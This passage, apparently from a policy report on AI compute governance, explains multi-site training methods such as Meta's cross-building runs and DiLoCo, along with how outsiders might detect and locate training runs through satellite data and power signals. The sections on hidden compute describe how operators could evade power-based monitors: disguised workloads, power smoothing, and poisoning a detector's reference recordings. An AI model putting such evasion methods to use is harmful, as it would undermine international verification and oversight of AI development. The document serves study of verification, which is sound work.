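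The run would fit with different numbers, and a run on 128 GPUs could go almost anywhere. But the developer would still be taking over existing accelerators that someone else was using.

A training run's state can move between facilities, but the computing capacity it needs can't. Software can reassign a cluster to another job within minutes, but it can't enlarge the cluster or build a new one. A data centre's electricity supply is especially hard to change. *Meta's Hyperscale Infrastructure* describes it as fixed at construction and difficult to expand over the building's life of 20 to 30 years. When Meta wanted a single cluster of 129,000 H100 GPUs and had no building that could hold it, the company emptied five working data centres. It presented doing this in "a matter of months" as an achievement.

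## Multi-site training: one run in several places

In multi-site training, several facilities carry out one training run at the same time. A cluster spread over five buildings, like Meta's, makes this possible.

A developer training one model across several sites can keep all the machines exactly synchronized at every step, as in ordinary training, but this requires very good connections between the buildings. Alternatively, each site can train by itself for a while and only occasionally combine its results with the others'. This requires far less communication, but it changes the training method and possibly the resulting model.

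### Why runs outgrow a building

The main limits are electricity and space. The racks in Microsoft's newest data centres hold up to 72 GPUs and draw about 140 kilowatts each, so 100,000 GPUs need roughly

100,000 ÷ 72 × 140 kW ≈ 194 MW

A million GPUs need about 1.9 gigawatts, nearly twice what Hut 8 plans for its whole campus. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta and Harvard, says that Meta is preparing for models that will need millions of GPUs. It also says that power grids can't support even hundreds of thousands of GPUs working together in one location. This seems to conflict with Microsoft's statement that each of its Fairwater sites houses a single cluster of about that size, so the limit evidently depends on the site. But Microsoft also says that the largest training jobs are "quickly outpacing the power and space constraints of a single facility".

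Smaller developers reach the limit much sooner. *GeoMesh* (2026) proposes a method for training across regions because many organisations can't get enough GPUs in any one data centre. *Improving training time and GPU utilization in geo-distributed language model training* (2024) cites cloud users who couldn't book even a few GPUs at a given site, partly because inference used up to 90% of AI compute.

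### Why distance slows training

In ordinary training, as in the Baguettotron run, all the accelerators combine their results at every step before any of them continues. In a larger run, each group of accelerators holds a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and the groups average the changes they calculate, called gradients. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, describes the process as a sequence of global barriers, which keep the replicas from drifting apart.

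An example with invented numbers shows what this costs over a long distance. Two regions train a trillion-parameter model together over a link of 100 gigabits per second. Each step takes 10 seconds of computation, and the gradient takes up two bytes per parameter. At every step, each region must send the other

10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 TB, or 16 × 10¹² bits

which takes 160 seconds. Even if all the computation could go on during the exchange, the accelerators would be busy only about 6% of the time. Moving a run of this size to another region took 19 minutes in the earlier example, but the developer had to do that only once.

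A bigger link solves much of the problem. At 9,000 gigabits per second, roughly the average rate at which Meta copies data between its regions, the exchange would take less than two seconds. Money can't remove the delay, though, because light takes about a millisecond to travel 200 kilometres through glass fibre, and a single step can involve many exchanges that have to wait for one another. *PowerScale* (2026), another proposal for training across data centres, puts the overhead of communicating over long-distance networks orders of magnitude above that within one site. *JEEVES* (Deng, Song and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that existing ways of dividing up a training job perform poorly over the links between data centres.

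### Meta's runs across buildings

Meta has nevertheless trained models across several buildings while keeping all replicas synchronized at every step. According to Li and colleagues, Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs in several.

Meta arranges such a job so that the GPUs that communicate most are closest together. A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so engineers divide it. Some divisions split the arithmetic within a single layer. The GPUs that share a layer exchange data constantly, so Meta keeps them inside one "AI zone", which is part of a building. Engineers also assign different layers to different groups of GPUs, which pass intermediate results to one another and can be in different zones. Between buildings, the GPUs exchange only gradients and updated parameters. Much of that exchange can overlap with computation, because the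 gradients for one layer can travel while the GPUs are still working on another.

With this arrangement, 11.3% of the network traffic passes between buildings. Those links would need three to eight times their capacity for all the GPUs to use them at full speed at once. The delay between buildings stays below 85 microseconds 99% of the time, compared with 40 microseconds inside a building. Li and colleagues say that Meta has run jobs on 100,000 GPUs this way since it trained Llama 4, with high GPU utilisation and a stable network.

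That evidence comes from real training runs, but over short distances. Light travels 17 kilometres through fibre in 85 microseconds, so the buildings are probably no further apart than that.

For regions more than 200 kilometres apart, the same paper relies on a testbed and simulations. The testbed connects clusters of H100 GPUs through spools of up to 500 kilometres of fibre, which reproduce the delay between distant sites. A network simulator extends the results to a job on 100,000 GPUs. In the simulation, delay alone slowed training only slightly. At 1,000 microseconds, which corresponds to about 200 kilometres, each step took 7% longer than at 50 microseconds.

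But long links also lose more data. Meta's networks lose packets (the small units in which data travels) more than 20 times as often between regions as inside a building. When the simulated network lost one packet in 5,000, the same increase in delay made each step 30% longer, because the sender had to resend the lost data over the whole distance.

When the links between buildings have limited capacity, the best way to divide the job also depends on the model. Li and colleagues compared putting different replicas in different buildings, as Meta does now, with splitting the model's layers between buildings. The links had a sixteenth of the capacity needed for full-speed traffic. Separating the replicas was 28% faster for a model that uses all of its 17 billion parameters on every token. Splitting the layers was up to 49% faster for a mixture-of-experts model, which consists partly of many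 specialised sections, called experts, and uses only a few of them on each token. Adding experts increases the amount of gradient data to send but doesn't change the size of the intermediate results passed between layers.

Li and colleagues built a program to choose among such layouts. Small test jobs ran up to 65% faster with the layouts it chose than with Meta's production settings, but the simulated job on 100,000 GPUs ran only 1% to 8% faster, evidently because Meta's engineers had already tuned it well.

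All these layouts are what the paper calls "lossless", meaning they change how the work is divided without shortcuts that could affect what the model learns. Meta considered only lossless layouts because its model developers would have to account for the changes from any other kind when they tune and debug their models.

### Microsoft's link between Wisconsin and Atlanta

Microsoft's plans involve much longer distances. In November 2025 it announced a second Fairwater site, near Atlanta, which GeekWire puts roughly 700 miles from the first, in Wisconsin. Microsoft said that a dedicated optical network, the AI WAN (wide-area network), connected the two, and says it added more than 120,000 miles of fibre across the United States in a year. It says it designed the sites to handle "single, massive AI workloads across multiple sites". Spreading a workload this way would also spread its electricity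 demand over different parts of the grid.

The announcement is good evidence that Microsoft has built and connected the sites, but it doesn't name any model that trained at both at once. Microsoft could deliver much of what it promises, such as better use of idle GPUs, even if each job ran entirely at one site. The two halves of a reinforcement-learning run could also run at separate sites without the sites exchanging gradients at every step.

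Light needs at least 5.6 milliseconds to cover 700 miles of fibre, nearly three times the longest delay in Meta's simulated training jobs. Ordinary training may still be practical at that distance with enough capacity and careful scheduling, but neither Microsoft's announcement nor Meta's paper shows anyone doing it.

### DiLoCo: synchronising rarely

Sites with slow links between them can also simply use the links less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a method for this called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". It divides the accelerators into learners, each with its own replica and its own share of the data. The learners train separately for H steps and then combine their results:

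Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m), summed over all M learners

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

Here θ_old is the parameters that all the learners shared after the last exchange, and θ_m is learner m's parameters H steps later. The difference between them is how far that learner has moved. Δ is the average of these differences, and DiLoCo treats it as the gradient of one very large step. A formula called the outer optimiser (OuterOpt) uses Δ to calculate the new shared parameters, from which every learner continues.

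Suppose two learners start with a parameter at 1.00. After H steps, one has moved it to 0.80 and the other to 0.90. The differences are 0.20 and 0.10, so their average, Δ, is 0.15. The simplest outer optimiser would subtract Δ from the old value and get 0.85, the plain average of the two new values. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also has momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. This produces much better models than plain averaging.

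*DiLoCo* (2023) tested intervals of 50 to 2,000 steps between exchanges and settled on 500. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) points out that each exchange requires as much communication as the one in an ordinary training step, so the total falls only because there are fewer exchanges. At that interval, the two regions in the example above would compute for 5,000 seconds and then spend 160 seconds on an exchange, so communication would take up about 3% of the time.

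According to *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), each DiLoCo replica should ideally run on machines in one place with fast connections between them. A replica of a very large model therefore still needs a large cluster, and a developer can't scatter it over any machines that happen to be free.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

In the original DiLoCo, learners still have to wait for one another at each exchange, so one slow or broken learner delays them all. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind version that removes this wait.

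A separate program called the syncer keeps the shared version of the model. In the experiments, it divided the parameters into 24 fragments and updated one fragment per step, so each fragment got an update every 24 steps. For each update, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum K, have reported their progress. K was usually 1. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits a little longer so that more learners can take part. It then collects the fragment from each of them and gives each learner's version a weight:

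weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

Both numbers count what the learner has done since it last received an update to that fragment. A learner gets more weight if it has processed more text, and more still if it did so in fewer steps. A missing learner has a weight of zero. The syncer applies the outer optimiser to the combined result and sends out the new fragment, while the learners continue training. A learner that returns after a long absence copies the current state from a healthy one and rejoins the run.

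The researchers then simulated how hardware faults would affect this system. They assumed that a fault interrupts each chip once a year on average, so a system of 2.4 million chips would have a fault about every 13 seconds on average. The table gives the modelled goodput, the share of allocated machine time spent on useful training steps.

| Learners | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
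|---|---|---|---|
| 1, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| 1, elastic | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| 4 | 96% | 82% | 73% |
| 8 | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 | 99% | 93% | 86% |

An elastic system can drop the machines affected by a fault and continue with the rest, but it has to pause for tens of seconds to rearrange itself. This pause stops the entire run if there is one learner, but only a sixteenth of the system if there are sixteen.

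*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), the company's post about the research, makes the advantage look larger than this. It compares a goodput of 88% with 27% for ordinary training, but the 27% is for a system without elasticity, and an elastic one would reach 58%. The post also says that the method cuts the bandwidth needed to link eight data centres from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. The lower figure requires compressing the exchanged values to four bits each. Without compression, the method needs 3.3 gigabits per second, still a sixtieth of the ordinary requirement.

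Those bandwidth figures are for a model with 5 billion parameters and one-second steps. A trillion-parameter model is 200 times as large. If bandwidth rises in proportion to model size, the larger model would need about 660 gigabits per second without compression, or less if its steps took longer.

### How good are the models, and how real are the tests?

In DeepMind's own tests, the models performed about as well as those from ordinary training, with differences so small that they may well be noise. A 5-billion-parameter model scored an average of 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for its ordinary counterpart. In the largest comparison, at 9 billion parameters, the decoupled model scored slightly higher on text (68.0 against 67.8) and slightly lower on images (55.3 against 56.2).

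Other researchers have had worse results with related methods. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) tested a version of DiLoCo that produced worse models than ordinary training, as Douillard, Rush and colleagues acknowledge. *GeoMesh* reports that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 11.7% worse for the same amount of training data when sites updated a model without waiting for one another. That figure may not apply to Decoupled DiLoCo, because *GeoMesh* proposes a rival method in which the sites do wait, and Decoupled DiLoCo handles late results differently from many asynchronous methods. DeepMind's largest comparison used a model less than a hundredth the size of the trillion-parameter jobs that Microsoft describes, so these results don't show whether a frontier model would lose quality.

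DeepMind also tested the method over real distances. It trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The run was about as fast as one with all the learners in the same data centre. Ordinary training over the same distances was more than 10 to 20 times slower, though the researchers call the comparison with ordinary training "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning such a run on that scale would have reserved more bandwidth.

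The goodput figures are much further from reality. DeepMind's physical deployments used on the order of a thousand chips, while its simulations covered up to 2.4 million. The simulated faults struck chips at random, and the affected machines came back after a delay. Losing a site would stop everything there at once, possibly for good. Douillard reports that training continued when the team deliberately removed entire learners, which is closer to losing a site, but those learners rejoined the run later. The 86% figure for sixteen learners therefore measures tolerance of scattered, temporary faults, not the share of a run that would survive the destruction of a data centre.

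### What has changed since 2024

Choudhury and colleagues warned in 2024 about splitting a job across regions. Meta's training of Llama 4 is consistent with that warning, because the buildings it used were close together. But it goes beyond what Meta's MAST scheduler could do at the time, when each job had to stay within one cluster. Part of the change was in the scheduler. @Scale's *Scheduler and Sharding Considerations for Network Efficiency* (2024) announces a talk on how Meta adapted MAST to match the way a job is divided to the layout of the network.

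Ordinary training still performs badly over modest links between distant regions, as DeepMind's test confirms. Since 2024, developers have gained a method that tolerates such links and has worked on models of up to 12 billion parameters. Companies such as Microsoft are also building far better links, which might make the ordinary method practical over long distances too.

Decoupled DiLoCo also makes large runs easier to place, because its learners don't all have to start together or use the same chips. In one test, DeepMind combined two generations of TPU. The slowest learners were 18% behind the fastest before the researchers added further differences in speed. The resulting model was about as good as one trained with every learner waiting for the slowest.

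In the earlier migration example, a developer needed 16,000 accelerators but could free only 13,000 in each of three regions. If the run could use multi-site training, the developer could split it between two of those regions and resume at full size.

Learners can join for part of a run. DeepMind simulated a day-night cycle in which a run with four permanent learners could temporarily grow to sixteen. The extra capacity was available for half of the computation, and the run finished in 62% of the usual time. The ordinary method took 80% of that time with the same extra chips.

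### Which facility runs the training?

A multi-site run has no single facility that runs the training. A run like Llama 4's can still be attributed to one group of buildings, because every building takes part in every step. With DiLoCo, each learner has a complete and slightly different version of the model and could continue training it alone. If the learners are in different regions, every region is training the model, and none is indispensable the way an ordinary run's only cluster is.

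The sites may also contribute unequally and at different times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run lasts 60 days. Site A supplies 8,000 accelerators and site B supplies 4,000, both around the clock. Site C supplies 12,000, but only for eight hours a night, when it has fewer users to serve. Their contributions are

A: 8,000 × 60 = 480,000 accelerator-days

B: 4,000 × 60 = 240,000 accelerator-days

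C: 12,000 × 60 × 8/24 = 240,000 accelerator-days

Site A does half the work of the training run, but site C has more accelerators on the run than A at three in the morning and none at noon. A treaty clause about "the facility that runs the training" could apply to A alone, to all three sites, or to C at night and A by day, depending on how the treaty defines the phrase.

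## What an outsider can infer about the work in a facility

A government trying to locate a rival's training run usually can't access the operator's records or buildings. It has to start with easier questions, such as whether a facility exists and how large it is, and use the answers to narrow down the harder ones, with weaker evidence at each step.

| Question | Public evidence | Where it gives out |
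|---|---|---|
| Does the facility exist? | Satellite images, permits, news, company announcements | Small sites, and places that publish few permits |
| How large is it? | Visible cooling equipment, permits, power contracts, company statements | The type and number of chips, which analysts usually have to estimate |
| Who uses it? | Company filings, announcements, press reports | Confidential leases, and how tenants divide the site |
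| Is it busy? | Heat, and electricity use if anyone publishes it | How much computing the electricity pays for |
| Is it training or serving? | Regular swings in power, if anyone outside can measure them | Smoothed power, and other work with a similar rhythm |
| Which run is it? | Announcements and leaks | Nearly everywhere else |

### Finding the buildings and estimating their size

Large data centres are hard to hide, and the public record on them is good. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps an open database of AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, researchers usually learn of a site from the news, a company announcement or another database, then study satellite images, local permits and company disclosures. In September 2026 the database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to *AI data centers*. By 3 December the estimate was 46%,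 with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Even at the top of that range, the database would miss about a fifth of the world's AI compute.

The unmapped sites probably include many small ones and few giant ones. Epoch AI mostly looks for the largest data centres and acknowledges that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. Its coverage is also better in the United States than elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of possible verification methods, cites an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. But 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs draw about 130 megawatts, so a site can exceed 10 megawatts and still be far too small for a frontier run.

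To estimate a site's size, Epoch AI's researchers often start from the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. They identify the type of cooling unit in a satellite image, count the units, and calculate

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

where IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can use. They then divide by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. With invented numbers, a site with 200 megawatts of IT power and chips of 1,000 watts each, plus 74% for the surrounding equipment, would hold

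200,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 1.74) ≈ 115,000 chips

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT-power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For this site, that means a range of about 82,000 to 161,000 chips. The chip type may also be wrong, because Epoch AI often infers it from what the owner was buying a few months before the site opened.

Larger errors happen when someone misreads an image. Epoch AI's researchers first misidentified the cooling equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Independent sources help catch such mistakes. For one of OpenAI's Stargate sites, the researchers had six independent sources, which put the power capacity of each building between 139 and 190 megawatts.

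States can presumably do better than this, since intelligence services have their own satellites and analysts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions a commercial model from the research firm SemiAnalysis that also uses satellite images. The existence and approximate size of the largest sites are therefore hard to keep secret.

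### Who uses a site, and how hard it works

Epoch AI says that even after a perfect analysis of a data centre, it sometimes doesn't know who uses the site or how much of it they use. Filings and press reports fill some of the gaps, but they can quickly go out of date, as they did when tenants changed at Nscale's campus.

A site can be larger than the largest cluster in it. Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, even if no network connects them. A site with 100,000 chips could hold one cluster of that size or ten separate clusters of 10,000, and only the single cluster could run a job that needs all 100,000 chips to work in step.

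Whether a site is busy is partly visible from outside. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to find out when a data centre has started operating. Electricity use would be a better measure of activity, but it is a poor measure of computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe a machine's power as

P = r × F + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation uses, and P₀ is the power that goes to everything else, such as cooling and idle chips. The operator can change r, for example by choosing a different number format or chip voltage, and a power meter can't distinguish a little expensive computing from a lot of cheap computing.

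They calculated how much undeclared work an operator could hide from an inspector who knows the declared work and has a perfect meter. As a fraction of the machine's capacity, the energy reading can't rule out hidden work up to

β = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + an allowance for overheads

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation might need, and r_hidden is the least that a hidden operation might need. Suppose the declared work uses half the machine, each declared operation needs between 1.0 and 1.5 units of energy, and a hidden one needs 0.8. Ignoring overheads, the operator could hide

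0.5 × (1.5 − 1.0) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.31

or about 31% of the machine's capacity. The inspector has to allow for expensive declared work, so an operator who does it cheaply can spend the difference on something else. The hidden work must also fit into the machine time left over, which in this case it does.

The worst-case β, based on measurements from Nvidia A100 GPUs, was 1.16. β can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. The worst case combines several assumptions that might not all hold at once, but a deliberately deceptive schedule still achieved a β of at least 0.41. An outsider with no declaration to compare with the meter readings would know even less.

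### Telling training from serving

Four studies tested whether physical measurements can distinguish training from other work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used once-a-second readings from nine counters built into Nvidia GPUs, including power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current sensor clamped around the power cables of a single H200 GPU. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of sensor to check whether a GPU was doing only the work its operator had declared. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured the electricity supply of a whole facility, but only in simulation.

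| Study | Data | Main result | False alarms | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% of readings classified correctly | 3.1% | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest disguised work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work | Included in the accuracy figure | 48–88% detection, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
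| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings | At least 99.9% of training windows detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | No detection when the reference recordings were corrupt |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility power | At least 96% of training runs detected from five minutes of power readings | 1% | 27% of five-minute windows detected |

Training is recognisable because it involves work that inference doesn't. Calculating how the parameters should change takes about twice as much computation as processing the input, and the parameters must then be updated. Gargiulo and Kulp found the update especially easy to recognise. Its speed depends mainly on the GPU's memory, so the chip does less calculation and its power draw briefly dips.

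The hardest disguise to detect in their tests was training only a small set of extra parameters and mixing the updates, which are then very short, with ordinary inference. The four disguises tested cut training speed by 28% to 69% compared with training the whole model normally. Training only a few extra parameters is also a poor way to pre-train a new model, so this disguise is more relevant to hidden fine-tuning than to hidden frontier runs.

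High accuracy on one GPU doesn't help an observer who can't get near it. Rahman and Tajdari's method best suits a cloud provider checking its own tenants, because an operator that controls the software could falsify the counters. Gargiulo and Kulp avoid that problem with an external sensor, but say it would need physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site. Their results are good evidence of what an inspector could do but weak evidence of what a rival government can do from abroad.

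The simulated facility is closer to the outsider's position. GPUs that train in step all calculate at the same time and then all exchange results, which takes less power, so the facility's power use rises and falls about once a second. GPUs running inference are less synchronized because requests arrive and finish at different times.

A real run isn't perfectly regular, though. Overheated chips and congested network links can slow it for anything from seconds to hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a frequency as it drifts. In the simulations, sharing the facility with smaller jobs did little to hide the main run, which the method detected every time, even when that run accounted for only a fifth of the AI power.

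Disguising a training run made it harder to detect but required more compute. The best disguise tested varied the amount of work in each training step to break up the rhythm. It hid 73% of five-minute windows, but over a full day the detection method still caught 87% of the runs, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In a real training test, the same disguise needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, but the model had only 30 million parameters, so the extra compute needed for a frontier model could be quite different.

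The larger weakness is that the facility data is synthetic. The researchers took most of their model of training power from published measurements, but they had to invent their model of inference power and haven't checked it against a real facility. The 1% false-alarm rate applies only if the power use of real inference resembles that model.

The method detects a regular rhythm, but large batches of inference can have the same rhythm, as can a group of servers that only reads incoming prompts. A site that only generates answers for a reinforcement-learning run poses the opposite problem, because it is part of training but its chips are doing inference. The review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary as the two become more alike.

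To use the simulated method, an outsider also needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Utilities normally compare planned with actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025). Someone with only those figures could see how much electricity a site used, but not the one-second rhythm.

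### Why operators smooth their power

Operators have a strong reason to remove that rhythm even if they have nothing to hide. Choukse and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describe training jobs in which GPU power drops from near its rated maximum to almost idle whenever the chips stop to communicate. The swing grows with the number of GPUs working in step and can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts.

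The timing of the swings can cause as much trouble as their size. In the training job that Choukse and colleagues measured, most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Long transmission lines and groups of generators have natural frequencies in or near that range, and repeated swings at a natural frequency can build up. Choukse and colleagues cite a disturbance in January 2019, when a faulty generating unit in Florida drove swings of about 200 megawatts that stopped only after operators took the unit out of service. AI was not involved, but a large training job could produce larger swings. *EasyRider* (2026) says that some new data-centre projects have been refused because of this problem, and proposes a power supply to deal with it.

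The engineers test three ways to smooth power swings. Software can give the GPUs extra calculations whenever their power starts to fall. Microsoft's version, Firefly, could hold the power at up to 100% of the GPU's rated level while slowing the main job by less than 5%, though the extra calculations waste energy. GPU settings can limit how fast the power changes and keep it above a minimum. Batteries or other storage in the racks can absorb power when demand is low and release it when demand is high. When a rack's power dropped rapidly by 80% in a test of the EasyRider prototype, the power it took from the grid changed gradually over tens of seconds.

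Microsoft is using all three approaches in its own data centres. In its announcement of the second Fairwater site, it says that it and its industry partners have developed supplementary workloads, power thresholds enforced by the GPUs, and on-site energy storage to keep the grid stable. Microsoft doesn't say how much of the oscillation remains.

A steady load could therefore come from inference or from smoothed training. Some ways of smoothing the load may hide training better than others. Kimpson and colleagues simulated an operator that used more power during the quiet part of each step, and their method still found every run. They didn't simulate energy storage, which they expect could make the load look flat from outside without slowing training. An inspector could still see the rhythm by putting a meter between the storage and the chips, but an outsider can't choose where the meter goes.

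### From a sign to a site

Even a fairly reliable sign of training may leave an analyst with the wrong facility. Suppose, with invented numbers, that exactly one of 20 sites hosts a particular run. An analyst looks for a sign that appears at 90% of sites hosting such a run and at 20% of other sites. Before looking, each site has a 5% chance of being the host. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a flagged site is the host:

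(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.045 ÷ 0.235 ≈ 19%

The sign flags the host nine times out of ten, but it also has a 20% chance of falsely flagging each of the 19 other sites. On average it flags 0.9 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.7 sites, at most one of which is the host.

The information also ages. If there is a one-in-five chance that the run has since moved, with each of the other sites equally likely to receive it, the probability becomes

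0.8 × 0.191 + 0.2 × (0.809 ÷ 19) ≈ 16%

The second term is the small chance that the run was somewhere else and has moved to the flagged site.

Migration makes surprisingly little difference here. The number of candidates matters far more. If the run is so large that only three of the sites could host it, each starts with a one-in-three chance, and the probability for a flagged site before any move is

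(1/3 × 0.9) ÷ (1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.2) = 0.30 ÷ 0.433 ≈ 69%

If the chance of a move is again one in five, but the move is now to one of the other two large sites, the figure is still about 58%. For a run small enough to fit at any of 100 sites, the original calculation gives only 4%.

Scale therefore undoes much of the concealment that shared clouds provide. The analyst in the three-site case learned nothing new about the workload and used only published size estimates from Epoch AI and others. Sites also vary widely in capacity. Epoch AI estimates that one of Huawei's AI data centres has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus II, the largest in the world. The capacity of the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, so a run that needs the newest site may have very few alternatives. Multi-site training weakens this argument, because several smaller sites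 can together host a run too large for any one of them.

The 20% false-alarm rate in the example also covers both sites that aren't training at all and sites that are training a different model. If the analyst had a perfect detector of training, and four of the other 19 sites were training their own models, the detector would flag five sites. Each would have a 20% chance of being the right one, hardly better than before. Kimpson and colleagues say that working out which run a power signal belongs to, and how large that run is, would require measuring the total energy used. That measurement limits hidden computing only weakly.

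A second sign with the same error rates would raise the original 19% to about 52%, but only if its errors were independent of the first sign's. Two power measurements at the same site would probably share errors. A leaked schedule or a well-placed employee would be more useful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources, including whistleblowers and interviews, as highly feasible within a year. Such a source can identify the run, which none of the sensors in these studies can do.

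### What operators' cooperation would add

A cooperating operator can answer most of these questions from its own files. Proposals for AI agreements rely on that cooperation mainly through providers' records, registration and inspections. None of the three operated as an international system in 2026, and that year's technical studies still discuss agreements on AI compute as something for the future.

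Cloud providers already have customer accounts and job records. Under some proposals, they would also classify their customers' work and report large training runs. A developer might split a run among several providers to keep each part below the reporting threshold, so every provider would have to recognise training on its own machines. Rahman and Tajdari designed their classifier partly for this purpose. The research prototype works on real hardware, but its average accuracy fell from 98.2% to 92.2% when workloads were disguised in ways missing from its training data, including ways designed with knowledge of earlier classifiers.

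From October 2023, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations to the US federal government. At Epoch AI's figure of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for an H100, and assuming 40% efficiency, 10,000 H100s would take about 145 days to reach that threshold. The government rescinded the order in January 2025, as Rahman and Tajdari note. Researchers have also proposed registers of AI chips and ways to verify where the chips are. A register of large clusters would answer the first questions in the table, such as whether a facility exists and how large it is, but Rahman and Tajdari argue that it isn't enough unless the regulator also understands what the chips are doing.

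Inspections could check both the building and the work done there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear facilities. Inspectors would compare a data centre with its design to look for hidden rooms for undeclared computers. Cameras would watch for anyone moving the chips or tampering with equipment, and suppliers' documents and satellite images would help find sites the operator hadn't declared.

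An inspector with access to the building can learn much more from the measurements. Hidden work that a power reading can't exclude is denoted β. The inspector can reduce it from 1.16 to 0.059 by re-running the declared work under its original conditions, with several further restrictions on the operator. Kimpson's method also needs access, because someone must first record the normal current of the permitted work. It then flags any current that doesn't match, so it needs no examples of training. In tests on one GPU, with a small model of 168 million parameters, it detected all 188 episodes in which the operator alternated secret training with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

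But the operator may be able to spoil the reference recordings by including training in them. Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training, a minute and a half in total, to the 340 windows of permitted work that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then completely missed one kind of hidden training, in which a training program ran beside the declared inference, and it raised no alarms to show that anything was wrong. It still flagged more than 99% of the windows when the inspector tested it with ordinary training, so the usual test wouldn't have exposed the problem either.

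Some proposals would build the monitoring into the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes meters that would count a chip's activity and classify work from signs such as how many accelerators are used and how they communicate. The protected hardware these meters need was not yet available in 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one of the main designs as at an early stage, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham say that tamper-resistant ways of reading such meters don't yet exist.

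Governments might not welcome this transparency, and there is disagreement about whether it would make deterrence more stable. A developer trying to escape inspection could spread its work over many small sites, which would make sensors and satellite images less useful. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that an extremely decentralised network would probably need many accomplices, any of whom might talk to an inspector.

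## What losing a facility does to a training run

An analyst who correctly locates a training run can't tell from that alone what would happen if the facility stopped working. The run might pause for an hour, finish months late or never finish.

An interruption is a temporary stop, and large runs go through hundreds of them. A delay is how much later a run finishes than it otherwise would have. A run ends permanently if no copy of its state survives, or if the developer can't find machines for it or decides it is no longer worth finishing.

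The delay to a run can also differ from the delay to the whole project. A developer that loses a building normally still has its staff, code, data and saved models. A rival presumably cares most about when the developer will have a model of a certain ability. That date may slip by less than the run does, for instance because a better run was about to start elsewhere, or by more, because the lost accelerators were also needed for later work. A developer that loses a quarter of its accelerators and doesn't replace them needs 16 months for work it had planned to finish in 12.

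### Calculating the delay

The delay to a run has three parts:

delay = L + R + W × (1/c − 1)

L is the time it takes to repeat the work done since the last surviving checkpoint. R is the restart time, from the loss of the facility until training resumes. W is the work that remained when the facility was lost, measured in days at the original speed. c is the share of its original capacity that the run has afterwards. If c is 0.5, the remaining work takes twice as long, so the last term equals W.

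L is usually the smallest part. A run that saves a checkpoint every hour loses, on average, half an hour of work when it stops without warning. Saving more often reduces the loss but also takes time, so *MoFa* (2025), a method for predicting pre-training time, counts checkpoint saving separately from useful training, the first start-up and recovery from faults. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes developers who lost substantial progress by returning to old checkpoints. A month later, they trained a model with 123 billion parameters, saved more often, and lost less. But if all the recent copies were in the building that was lost, frequent saving doesn't help, and L can be weeks.

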